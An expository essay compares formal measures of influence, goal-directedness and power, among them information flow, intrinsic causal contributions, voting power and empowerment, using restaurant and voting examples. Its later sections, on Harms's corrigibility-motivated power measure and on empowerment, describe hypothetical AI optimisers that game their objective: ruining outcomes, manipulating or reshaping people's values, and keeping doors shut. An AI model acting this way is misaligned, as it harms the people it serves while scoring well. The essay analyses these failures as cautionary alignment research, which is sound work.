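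An advertisement for soup is probably both. Suppose it raises the share of soup-lovers at the original restaurant from 50% to 70%. The share of diners who get soup should then rise from 50% to 59.6%. Dividing this 9.6-point rise by the 20-point rise in soup-lovers gives 0.48, the difference the preference makes. But if the advertisement also leads the kitchen to cook more soup, the rise will be larger, and the same calculation will wrongly attribute the effect of the extra soup to the preference. Eronen adds that researchers can realistically hold confounders fixed only for whole groups, and that results for groups don't carry over to individuals.

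Even if we could change a preference and nothing else, we would still have to decide which of its effects count, which other preferences to compare it with, and whether its origin matters. The result may also depend on whether the agent has time to change its habits and whether other people expected the change.

### Orders and faces

Suppose a cook ignores orders but can always tell from each diner's face which of two dishes the diner wants, and serves that dish. If preferences are evenly split, the information flow from preference to dish is 1 bit, and the flow from order to dish is zero. It isn't obvious which of these flows measures the diner's control over dinner.

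In an informal essay, tsvibt (2022) describes control as roughly what happens when values or drives have effects. The face-reading kitchen fits this description, since the diner's taste fully determines the meal. But it differs from the essay's own example, in which a desire for ice cream controls where someone walks because the person chooses steps that lead to ice cream. The diner hasn't chosen a facial expression in order to get soup.

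The difference matters when people decide against what they want. If a diner craves soup but orders salad on a doctor's advice, this cook will still serve soup, because the cook responds to the craving and not the decision. But someone who can't speak or move may depend entirely on a carer who reads their face, and a score of zero would leave out something valuable to them.

We can use an approach that Pearl proposed in 2001 to measure the two paths separately, as we did for the waiter who corrected orders. All paths should count when measuring how much a person's preferences shape the world, but only the paths through their actions should count when measuring how much the person can do about the world. Someone who reports a single score needs to specify which paths it includes.

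### When tastes become more random

In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues use information theory to measure how specific a cause is to its effect. They show that this quantity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. They consider the states a cause could take, those it actually takes in some population, and those that are both possible and relevant. For a diner, these might be every taste anyone could have, the tastes people in the town actually have, and the tastes this diner might realistically come to have.

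Using the town's actual tastes creates a problem if anyone tries to raise the score. When 90% of diners prefer soup, the average influence of preferences at the original restaurant is 0.064 bits. Two ways of raising it are:

- Halve the kitchen's error rate, from 20% to 10%. The average rises to 0.12 bits.
- Leave the kitchen alone and persuade people to change their tastes until half of them prefer salad. The average rises to 0.173 bits.

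Persuasion has the larger effect, though every diner still gets the preferred dish only 74% of the time.

A distribution that nobody can influence removes this incentive. We could always give soup and salad equal weight, for example, or use channel capacity, which depends only on the channel. But the score would then no longer describe the people who live in the town.

### Where the preference came from

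Suppose an advertiser tosses a coin to decide whether to promote soup or salad. The advertisement makes every diner want the dish it shows, and the kitchen always serves what diners want. The information flow to the dish is 1 bit from the preference and 1 bit from the advertisement. Intervening on the preference removes the advertisement's influence on it, so the flow from preference to dish is the same as if the diners had made up their own minds.

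*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that does distinguish these cases. In its example, a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. If B had arrived on time, C would have been less late, but B may only have been passing on A's delay. B's intrinsic contribution is the extra delay that B itself adds.

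To define this, they write each variable as a function of its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it:

$$X = f(\text{parents of } X,\, N_X)$$

Substituting these functions into one another turns the outcome into a function of the noise terms alone. A variable's contribution is how much learning its noise term reduces uncertainty about the outcome. This amount can depend on which other noise terms we already know, so Janzing and colleagues average it over every order in which we could learn the noise terms. This average is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The contributions of all the variables then add up to the entropy of the outcome.

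When diners simply copy the advertisement, the preference has no noise of its own. It contributes zero, and the advertisement contributes the full 1 bit. Now suppose that 10% of diners react against the advertisement and want the other dish. The contribution of the preference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[I(N_V;O) + I(N_V;O \mid W)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,0 + 0.469\,] = 0.234 \text{ bits}$$

where $W$ is the advertised dish and $N_V$ records whether the diner reacts against it. The advertisement contributes the remaining 0.766 bits.

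The calculation corresponds to a structure-preserving intervention. Unlike an ordinary intervention, it keeps the function and the parents' values and redraws only the noise. The diner has still seen the same advertisement, but everything else that shaped the preference is drawn again and may turn out differently.

Both kinds of intervention are useful. In another of the paper's examples, three people write a document in turn, each adding one section. Each writer's intrinsic contribution is the section they wrote. But the third writer could also have corrected the first two sections, so the third has the most influence in the ordinary sense. The driver who transports a bank's cash could steal it, and so has a lot of influence on the bank's revenue in the ordinary sense. But an economist explaining why revenue varies would leave the driver out unless such thefts actually happen.

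A drawback of intrinsic contributions is that data may not determine them. Suppose that nobody reacts against advertisements, but 20% of diners ignore them and each toss a coin to choose between soup and salad. Preferences still match the advertisement 90% of the time, and an experiment that assigned advertisements at random would give the same results as before. But the preference now contributes 0.334 bits instead of 0.234. The two cases differ only in what the same diner would have wanted after seeing the other advertisement, which nobody can observe.

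Janzing and colleagues defend this dependence with the example of a secret message. When a text is scrambled with a random key, the result has no statistical connection to the original without the key. We would still say that the original text contributed to the scrambled version, because someone with the key could recover the original from it.

The result also depends on how far back the model goes. If we leave out the advertisement, we attribute the whole effect to the preference, and the preference's contribution shrinks as we add upbringing, culture and genes. A taste for soup that someone inherited from a grandmother can have the same intrinsic contribution as one that an advertiser implanted. We can use the measure to trace an influence to its source, but we need a separate account of manipulation to decide whether that source was legitimate.

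### Whether behaviour adjusts

The causal graph requires us to know $P(a \mid v)$, the probability of each action for someone with a given preference. After we change a preference, this probability may depend on how long we wait. Suppose a diner has ordered soup out of habit for years and starts to prefer salad overnight. The next day the diner orders soup anyway. A month later the habit is gone and the diner orders salad 90% of the time. With preferences evenly split, the flow from preference to dish is zero on the first day and 0.173 bits after a month.

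*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25% of the time it ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose we swap the two probabilities, so that the cheese is usually on the left. If the mouse has time to learn about the change, it will switch sides and still succeed 70% of the time. If we make the change for a single round without letting the mouse find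 out, it will still go right and succeed only 30% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" variable for every ordinary variable in the graph. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its policy, and the mechanism of the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy represents the mouse's ability to adapt.

Interventions can also test what an agent wants for its own sake. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in how slippery the floor is. This indicates that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

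By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room is too cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. Likewise, a machine-learning policy that stays fixed after training isn't an agent by itself, but it forms one together with the training process.

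The KL score does not reflect this distinction. The contrary kitchen delivers the dish the diner didn't order 80% of the time. A diner who knows this can order the opposite of what they want and get the preferred dish 74% of the time. A diner who doesn't adapt gets it 26% of the time. Both diners have a KL score of 0.173 bits.

Using adaptation as a test also has problems. A commenter on a summary of *Discovering Agents* objects that people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event, which blurs the boundary between ordinary variables and mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues themselves stress that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the analyst includes.

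### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that analysts can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the test finds an agent only in the description that includes them. They replace the yes-or-no test with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

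Calculating the score takes three steps:

1. Choose a utility function that the agent might be maximising.
2. For every average utility the agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents with the same goal but different levels of competence.
3. Find the one that best predicts what the agent actually does, and compare its predictions with those of a uniform guess.

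For a single decision between $n$ actions, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log_2 \pi'(a \mid s) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi'$ is one of the policies from the second step, and $s$ is what the agent observes. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

If a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best-predicting policy does the same, and the score is 0.278 bits (0.19 with the natural logarithms that MacDermott and colleagues use). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. Like the KL score, the unsigned score does not distinguish avoiding a goal from pursuing it, although the paper mentions that a minus sign could mark agents that do worse than chance.

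The goal-directedness score doesn't change if we rescale the utility function or add a constant to it, and it is zero if the agent can't affect the utility. Otherwise it may have little to do with how much the agent achieves. Suppose a diner always orders the preferred dish, but the kitchen gets the order right only 51% of the time. Ordering the preferred dish is still the best policy, and the diner follows it consistently, so the diner's goal-directedness is 1 bit. But the information flow from preference to dish is only about 0.0003 bits, because the preference makes little difference to which dish arrives.

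MacDermott and colleagues measured the goal-directedness of agents that followed the best policy for reaching a goal area on a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. The score was 37.8 in natural units when the goal area was one square, but only 16.8 when it was three squares. There are more ways to reach a larger goal area, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. When the researchers used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for every size of goal area. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained their behaviour better than the official one.

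This freedom to choose the goal can make the score meaningless. Any agent that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions, such as "do exactly what I do". MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes.

The score also doesn't measure adaptation. A diner who orders soup out of habit scores 1 bit for the goal of getting soup, as long as ordering it is the best way to get it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations the agent normally meets, and suggest calculating it under interventions too. This would be useful because a diner who kept ordering soup from a kitchen that served the opposite of each order would be easy to tell from one who wanted soup.

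### When others act on a forecast

Suppose a cook knows a regular customer so well that by the afternoon she can predict with 99% accuracy which dish he will want that evening. She makes that dish and ignores his order. Once he sits down, changing his preference won't affect the meal, but changing the long-standing tastes on which her forecast depends will.

Philosophers have studied this structure since the 1960s in the form of Newcomb's problem. Someone can take one or both of two boxes. A transparent box contains \$1,000. An opaque box contains \$1 million if a predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has been right 99% of the time. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that three rival theories of rational choice correspond to different operations on one causal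 graph:

- **Evidential decision theory** conditions on the choice, as if someone had merely observed it.
- **Causal decision theory** intervenes on the choice.
- **Functional decision theory** intervenes on the policy that produces the choice, and therefore on anything that depends on the policy, including the prediction.

The table gives the average winnings under each theory and how much information the choice or policy carries about the opaque box when both options are equally likely.

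| Operation | Take one box | Take both boxes | Information about the opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the choice | \$990,000 | \$11,000 | 0.919 bits |
| Intervene on the choice | \$500,000 | \$501,000 | 0 |
| Intervene on the policy | \$990,000 | \$11,000 | 0.919 bits |

The middle row is based on a 50% chance that the million is there. Taking both boxes is worth \$1,000 more whatever that chance is, because the choice can't change what the predictor has already done.

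The evidential and functional readings agree here, but they differ if both boxes are transparent. A person who sees the contents learns nothing more about them from their own choice, but their policy still affects what the predictor put there.

Experimenters could in principle find the middle row by randomly assigning which boxes people take, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that this would work only if the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. The same applies to the cook, because an intervention she can predict has already affected dinner.

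Even "intervening on the policy" can mean more than one thing. Suppose two computers run identical copies of a program. We could change the result on one machine, which leaves the other unchanged. Or we could ask what would happen if the program itself gave a different result, which changes both. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes the first as changing a physical fact about how the agent's body behaves, and the second as changing a logical fact about how its decision function behaves. If the program is equally likely to give either of two results, its result has 0 bits of influence on the other machine in the physical sense and 1 bit in the logical sense.

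Intervening on the present preference seems the better way to measure an agent's control at a particular moment, because it measures what would happen if the agent changed its mind. The broader intervention measures how far the agent's character has shaped the world, including the behaviour of everyone who anticipated that character. This influence can be large, but the agent may no longer be able to use it.

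### Harms's measure of power

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of power that deals with several of these problems. He wanted a formal account of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He thought a corrigible AI should increase people's power without manipulating them.

His graph contains a person's surroundings ($S$), values ($V$) and actions ($A$), and an outcome ($O$), such as what the person eats. The surroundings affect everything else. The values affect the outcome both through the actions and directly, for example through body language. Here $v$ is a complete set of values, which gives each outcome $o$ a number $v(o)$. The power of a person with values $v$ in surroundings $s$ is

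$$\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\substack{v' \sim Q,\;\; a \sim P(A \mid s,v) \\ o \sim P(O \mid s,v',a)}}\![\,v(o)\,] \;-\; \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\substack{v' \sim Q,\;\; a' \sim P(A \mid s,v') \\ o' \sim P(O \mid s,v',a')}}\![\,v(o')\,]$$

In the first term, the person acts on their real values $v$, but everything else in the world responds as if they had values $v'$ drawn at random from a distribution $Q$. Their real values can therefore affect the outcome only through their action. In the second term, the person acts on $v'$ too. The difference between the terms is how much better the outcome is, judged by $v$, because the person acted on $v$ rather than $v'$.

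Harms first tried comparing the person's action with doing nothing. He dropped this comparison because an AI that could read body language might wait for the person to do anything at all and then rearrange the world to suit them. The person would appear powerful even though their choice of action made no difference.

The distribution $Q$ is fixed in advance and gives more weight to simpler values. If $Q$ followed people's real values instead, an AI could raise their power by making those values more random. Power would also be zero if everyone were certain to have the same values, because $v'$ would always equal $v$.

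Harms also fixes the surroundings before considering different values, to prevent a kind of confounding. Suppose an AI draws a random number and uses it both to choose what to optimise for and to set a person's values. Someone who knew the values but not the number could infer it, and would conclude that the world suits this person well. Once we fix the surroundings, the number stays the same when we consider other values, so the match between the person's values and the world no longer looks like power. Others' earlier forecasts are also part of the surroundings, so influence through them doesn't count.

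In Harms's main example, a queen called Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time, so she gets pizza with probability 0.645 and the others with probability 0.1775 each. The average value is

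$$0.645 \times 80 + 0.1775 \times 10 - 0.1775 \times 50 = 44.5$$

If her orders came from random values, each food would be equally likely, and the average would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. The table compares her power with the information that passes from her values to her meal.

| Servants | Average value | Harms's power | KL score, all paths | KL score, orders only |
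|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the order 70% of the time | 44.5 | 31.2 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| Always bring the order | 70 | 56.7 | 1.016 | 1.016 |
| Always bring one of the other two foods | −15 | −28.3 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Read her mind and ignore orders | 80 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |

The mind-reading servants give Alice her favourite food every time, but she has no power. Harms counts only the path through the person's actions, which also answers the question about the face-reading cook. The third row, which is not from Harms, shows that his measure can be negative when Alice makes things worse for herself by acting on her values.

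Harms measures power as a difference in expected value, not in bits. If Alice cared half as much about food, so that pizza was worth 40, cake 5 and broccoli −25, her power would halve, but the KL scores would stay the same.

The measure takes $P(A \mid s,v)$ as given, so it leaves open how long people have to adjust to new values. It also ignores where their real values came from. An AI could therefore increase people's power by completely reshaping those people. To prevent this, Harms multiplied any gain in power by the similarity between people's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. He recognised that this was crude, because it would discourage an AI from even discussing the history of philosophy with someone who might change their mind as a result.

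### A reward for ruin

Harms warned from the start that his formulas were probably wrong. In 2025 he reported that an AI that maximised this kind of power might ruin the world. The fault is in the term that the formula subtracts, because an AI can raise the score by making that term as bad as possible, as well as by improving the first term.

In the second term, the action always comes from the same values that the rest of the world responds to, while in the first the two usually differ. A powerful AI that can read people's values could therefore obey requests that don't match the person's values and, when a request does match, make the outcome terrible by almost everyone's standards. In the rare cases where the random values $v'$ happen to equal $v$, the terrible outcome affects both terms equally and cancels out, so the strategy carries no penalty. But real people's requests usually match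 their values, so in practice the AI would nearly always choose the terrible outcome.

Harms considered two repairs. The first drops the subtracted term and maximises the average value of the remaining one. The second draws a third set of values, $v^*$, and lets the world respond to these in the subtracted term, while the action still comes from $v'$. Requests and values are then unrelated in both terms.

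A small example shows what each repair does. Suppose an AI runs a restaurant and $Q$ contains only two equally likely sets of values. Soup-lovers value soup at 1 and salad at 0, salad-lovers do the reverse, and both value a ruined meal at −100. The AI can also add a garnish to either dish. People who love that dish don't notice the garnish, but everyone else finds it as bad as a ruined meal.

| What the AI does | Original measure | Without the subtracted term | With a third set of values |
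|---|---|---|---|
| Serves what people request | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruins the meal if request and values match, and otherwise obeys | 50.5 | −49.5 | 0.25 |
| Serves what people request, with the garnish | 50.5 | 1 | 50.5 |

The original measure scores ruin far higher than obedience. Both repairs reverse this ranking. But with a third set of values, the AI still has a strong reason to add the garnish, because the formula subtracts what people would get if their requests came from someone else's values, and the garnish greatly reduces the amount subtracted. Harms noticed this kind of incentive in 2024 and wasn't sure how much to worry about it.

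Measures in bits also depend on a baseline, so maximising them can have similar results. If the original kitchen stopped serving soup to salad-lovers, the baseline for soup would fall from 0.5 to 0.37. A soup-lover's log-ratio score for soup would rise from 0.566 to 1 bit, although soup-lovers would get soup no more often than before.

Dropping the subtracted term avoids the garnish problem, but Harms worried that the AI would then respond to ambiguous requests by acting on whatever values are most common under $Q$. If most of those values favour an AI that gathers resources and influence on people's behalf, the AI might do so before anyone had made clear what they wanted. He also thought the third set of values made the formula more complicated without capturing what power means.

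He therefore withdrew the formalism and now recommends it only as a cautionary tale. He and the few people who checked the mathematics had missed a fairly simple error, and he advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents a person's values. He still considers corrigibility a promising goal for AI.

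## Influence compared with getting what one wants

Suppose a kitchen always serves whichever of its two dishes the diner doesn't want. If half of all diners prefer soup, the information flow from preference to dish is 1 bit, the most that two equally common preferences allow, yet nobody gets the dish they want. Now suppose that 90% of a town's diners prefer soup and its only restaurant serves nothing else. Nine diners in ten get what they want, but the flow is zero because each diner would have got soup whatever their preference.

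Either influence or attainment (the probability that an agent gets what it wants when it pursues it) can therefore be high while the other is zero. Voting researchers have studied this distinction for decades, since a voter can easily be on the winning side without having affected the result.

### Success, decisiveness and luck

In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry expressed the relation as an equation:

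$$\text{success} = \text{decisiveness} + \text{luck}$$

A voter is successful if the result matches their vote. The voter is also decisive if voting the other way would have changed the result. A voter who is successful but not decisive is lucky.

Suppose five people decide by majority, and all 32 combinations of votes are equally likely. A voter is decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time. Otherwise the other four determine the outcome, and the voter agrees with it by luck half the time, which adds 31.25%. The voter is therefore successful, meaning that the outcome matches their vote, 68.75% of the time.

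In this example, twice the probability of success equals one plus the probability of decisiveness. The 2004 draft of *Success Versus Decisiveness* proves that this relation holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. The relation led some researchers to treat success as decisiveness on a different scale, but Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2006) argue in *Success Versus Decisiveness* that the two are different and that success matters when we judge a voting rule.

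Success can depend on which way someone votes. If a proposal needs the support of all five voters, a supporter succeeds one time in 16, while an opponent always succeeds. People who mainly fear having a proposal imposed on them will like this rule far more than people who want change, even though both are decisive equally often, one time in 16.

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, hold that measuring success or decisiveness requires the voting rule and the probabilities of different votes. Similarly, measuring information flow requires a channel and a distribution of inputs.

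For a restaurant, the probabilities and the KL score may not be enough to separate decisiveness from luck. Suppose one kitchen follows the diner's preference on half of all evenings and tosses a coin on the others. The diner gets the preferred dish 75% of the time, 50% by being decisive and 25% by luck. A second kitchen follows the preference on 75% of evenings and serves the other dish on the rest. The diner also succeeds 75% of the time, but always by being decisive. Both kitchens have the same probabilities and a KL score of 0.189 bits. Voting rules don't have this ambiguity, because everyone knows the rule and an extra vote in favour can never defeat a proposal.

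It also matters whether we compare the result with what people chose or with what they wanted. At the original restaurant, diners get the dish they order 80% of the time but the dish they prefer only 74% of the time, because they sometimes misread the menu. Van den Brink and Steffen (2014), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, find that writers on voting often confuse the two comparisons. They propose "success" for getting what one chose and "satisfaction" for getting what one wanted. In votes where everyone acts at once, success and satisfaction normally coincide. They can differ when people vote in turn and the matter is settled before everyone has voted, because someone who never voted can still be pleased with the result.

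### Voting power in bits

The political scientist Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. Every driver complies, but Dahl has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. He measured power by how much a choice between two actions changes the probability of a result. Diskin and Koppel (2014) object that his measure gives the same value to a rise from 80% to 100% as to a rise from 40% to 60%. If both actions are equally likely, the mutual information between action and result is 0.108 bits in the first case and 0.029 bits in the second.

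In an earlier paper, Diskin and Koppel (2010), in *Voting power*, had defined two measures based on information theory. The first, "control", is the uncertainty about the result that remains once we know how everyone else voted, and that the voter's own choice then removes:

$$H(O \mid S) - H(O \mid S, A)$$

This is the conditional mutual information between the voter's own vote $A$ and the result $O$, given the others' votes $S$. When all combinations of votes are equally likely, it equals the probability that the voter is decisive, because a decisive vote resolves 1 bit of uncertainty and any other vote resolves none. In the five-person committee, each member has 0.375 bits of control.

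The second measure, "informativeness", is how much we learn about the result from this one vote alone, without knowing the others. This is ordinary mutual information. A committee that never has close votes shows why Diskin and Koppel wanted both. Its five members never split three to two, and the remaining 12 combinations are equally likely. Nobody is ever decisive, so everyone's control is zero. Yet if one member votes in favour, the proposal passes with probability 5/6, and if that member votes against, it passes with probability 1/6. The informativeness of each vote is therefore 0.35 bits. (Diskin and Koppel give about 0.66, which corresponds to a probability of 15/16 instead of 5/6.)

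*The Prediction Value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) uses the difference between the two probabilities, which is 2/3 here. This difference resembles the average causal effect, but it is based on observation instead of intervention. A leader who has no vote but whom the voters follow would have a positive prediction value, which seems right. Someone who merely tends to agree with the majority would also have a positive value. Koster and colleagues treat the value as a measure of influence only when votes are independent.

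Diskin and Koppel describe two possibilities for a member of the committee without close votes. The member may be so persuasive that at least three of the others always follow, or may be impressionable and always join the majority. The probabilities could be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether the member has power.

An agent can also have influence that the control measure doesn't count. In another of Diskin and Koppel's examples, parties A, B and C have 50, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament. A and B never agree, and C sides with each of them half the time. C has 1 bit of control, while A and B have none. But if C sides with A and we switch A's vote, A joins B and the result reverses. A's score is zero only because B's vote already reveals A's, so the measure doesn't account for what would happen if A voted differently.

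### Power as a range of attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from attainment instead. They ask how likely a person would be to reach each of many possible goals if they pursued it. A goal here is a value of the preference variable $V$. Let $C(v)$ be the probability of reaching goal $v$ when pursuing it, possibly reduced for goals that take longer to reach. The person's individual power is

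$$I_{\text{power}} = \log_2 \sum_v C(v)^{\zeta}$$

If someone can choose between $k$ goals and is sure to attain whichever they choose, their power is $\log_2 k$ bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from requirements. One is that adding a goal the person can't reach should change nothing. Another is that power over two unrelated situations should add up, which leads to the logarithm. Slowing down all goals equally should never change which of two situations gives more power, so the sum must contain $C(v)$ raised to an exponent $\zeta$. Shifting some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power, so $\zeta$ must be greater than 1, and they suggest 2.

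The last requirement is debatable. Someone who can reach either of two places with certainty has 1 bit of power for any $\zeta$. Someone who can reach any of four places, each with probability 1/2, also has 1 bit if $\zeta$ is 1 but none if $\zeta$ is 2. These two cases match the two rooms in Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment, where many participants preferred having more possible results, contrary to the requirement.

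With $\zeta = 1$ and $N$ possible goals, individual power is the logarithm of the ratio of average attainment to $1/N$, so it resembles a log-ratio score for getting what one wants. At the original restaurant it is $\log_2(0.74 + 0.74) = 0.566$ bits, the same as the log-ratio score for soup. It is zero if the kitchen tosses a coin. It is also zero if the kitchen serves only soup, because soup-lovers then always succeed and salad-lovers never do, so the average attainment is still $1/2$. If the kitchen always serves the unwanted dish, individual power is minus infinity.

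### From attainment to empowerment

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved how individual power relates to empowerment. The link is goal revelation, the mutual information $I(V;O_{1:n})$ between a person's goal and the whole course of events that follows. It measures how much an observer who sees everything that happens, but not the person's actions, could learn about the goal. The result is a chain of three inequalities:

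$$B \;\le\; I(V;O_{1:n}) \;\le\; I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{closed}}$$

The third quantity is the directed information from the person's actions to what happens, and the last is closed-loop empowerment. The first, $B$, is a floor that we can calculate from individual power:

$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e \log_2 (N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I_{\text{power}}}}{N}$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. If $e$ exceeds $(N-1)/N$, the error rate of a random guess, the floor is zero. The proof of each inequality uses a different idea.

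**Attainment implies revelation.** Suppose that all $N$ goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them. An observer can then guess that the person wanted whatever they got. This guess is right whenever the person attains their goal, so it is wrong with probability at most $e$. Fano's inequality limits the observer's remaining uncertainty. They may not know whether the guess is right, which accounts for $h(e)$, and if it is wrong, the goal is one of the other $N-1$. Subtracting this limit from the original $\log_2 N$ bits gives the floor.

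**Revelation can't exceed directed information.** In the model, the goal affects events only through the person's actions, and the directed information splits into two parts:

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = I(V;O_{1:n}) + I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n} \mid V)$$

The last term is the influence of variation in the actions that the goal doesn't explain, such as mistakes or experiments. It can't be negative, so the inequality follows. (The cook who reads faces and ignores orders would violate this inequality, because the diner's preference then affects the dish without any action.)

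Ordinary mutual information would not work in this step, because actions also respond to events. Suppose the kitchen chooses between two dishes by tossing a coin, and the diner smiles if the dish is the one they wanted. Someone who sees only the dish learns nothing about the diner's preference, but someone who also knows that the diner smiled can infer it. So the goal and events can depend on each other even when we know the actions, and the usual proof for channels in series assumes that they don't.

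Directed information can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the largest directed information that any way of behaving can produce. The person's actual behaviour, averaged over their possible goals, is one such way of behaving.

At the original restaurant, with evenly split preferences and $\zeta = 1$, the four quantities are:

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Floor, from an attainment of 0.74 | 0.173 |
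| Goal revelation, from preference to dish | 0.173 |
| Directed information, from actual orders to dish | 0.278 |
| Empowerment, with the best mix of orders | 0.278 |

The 0.105-bit gap in the middle comes from misread menus. A mistaken order affects the dish as much as an intended one, but it doesn't help an observer identify the preference.

If diners never misread the menu, all four values are 0.278 bits. This illustrates a general result about a deterministic pursuer, someone whose goal and observations so far completely determine the next action. Once we know the goal, we can predict every action from the observations, so the directed information is zero, as it was for the driver who follows a fixed rule. Any information the actions carry is therefore about the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that maximising directed information and pursuing a goal are opposite activities, because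 the first requires randomness that a rational pursuer tends to avoid.

Revelation can be less than $\log_2 N$ because different goals may lead to the same behaviour, as when one person orders soup for its taste and another for its warmth. It can also be lower because different behaviour may lead to the same events, as when the kitchen mixes up orders. If 100 goals lead to only two ways of behaving, revelation is at most 1 bit, however reliable the kitchen is.

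Individual power itself can be larger than empowerment, so only the floor belongs at the bottom of the chain. Heitzig and Potham prove that it is usually larger for a single perfectly rational choice when every result is a possible goal and $\zeta$ is 1. For diners who never misread the menu, individual power is $\log_2 1.6$, or 0.678 bits, and empowerment is 0.278 bits. Individual power here is the log-ratio score of a success, while empowerment is the average score over successes and failures, including the 20% of cases that fail and score −1.322 bits.

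### Influence over things nobody wants

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for empowerment, using the example of a person in a hall with doors to four rooms. The person wants to enter one of the rooms and has three steps to do so. In each step, they can try a door, flip one of seven switches on a board, or wait. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches work.

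If only the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable options at each step: seven switches and waiting. Three steps allow $8^3 = 512$ sequences of events, so empowerment is 9 bits. But someone who wants to enter a room never gets in. Trying the door does nothing, so an observer who sees only the unchanged hall learns nothing about which room they wanted.

When only the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall throughout. That makes 13 possible courses of events, so empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. The person always reaches the right room, and the observer gains 2 bits by learning which of the four it was.

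A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore makes the switches work and leaves every door shut. With $m$ switches, $N$ rooms and $T$ steps, empowerment is $T\log_2(m+1)$ bits if the switches work and $\log_2(NT+1)$ bits if the doors do, so adding switches or steps can make the robot's preference for the switches arbitrarily strong. The person might use the switches to signal which room they want, but this would raise revelation to at most 2 bits and would not open any doors.

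### A swapped interface

High revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Suppose a person wants one of two results, and each of two buttons produces one of them 90% of the time. The rest of the time, the machine shows the same error whichever button the person pressed. Someone then secretly swaps the wires, and the person keeps pressing the same button for each goal as before:

| Interface | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Attainment | Floor |
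|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons work as labelled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| Wires swapped | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

All columns except attainment are in bits. An observer can identify the goal equally well in both cases, since a result that is always the opposite of what the person wanted is as informative as the right one. Mutual information depends on how distinct the results for different goals are, so swapping the results between goals doesn't change it. Therefore, no calculation based on revelation alone can guarantee any level of attainment.

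A person who discovers the swap can press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. The 0.9 bits reflect what the person could achieve after learning this, while the attainment of zero reflects what they achieve with their present habits. A person can easily get used to two swapped buttons but may never work out an interface with thousands of scrambled functions.

### Comparing the hit rate with chance

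The floor in the chain requires goals that never overlap, but most real goals do. One dinner can satisfy someone who wants soup, someone who wants a hot dish and someone who wants to spend less than \$10. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore prove a second lower bound, the satisfaction floor, which needs only two numbers:

$$I(V;O_{1:n}) \;\ge\; (1-P)\log_2\big[(1-P)/(1-q)\big] + P\log_2(P/q)$$

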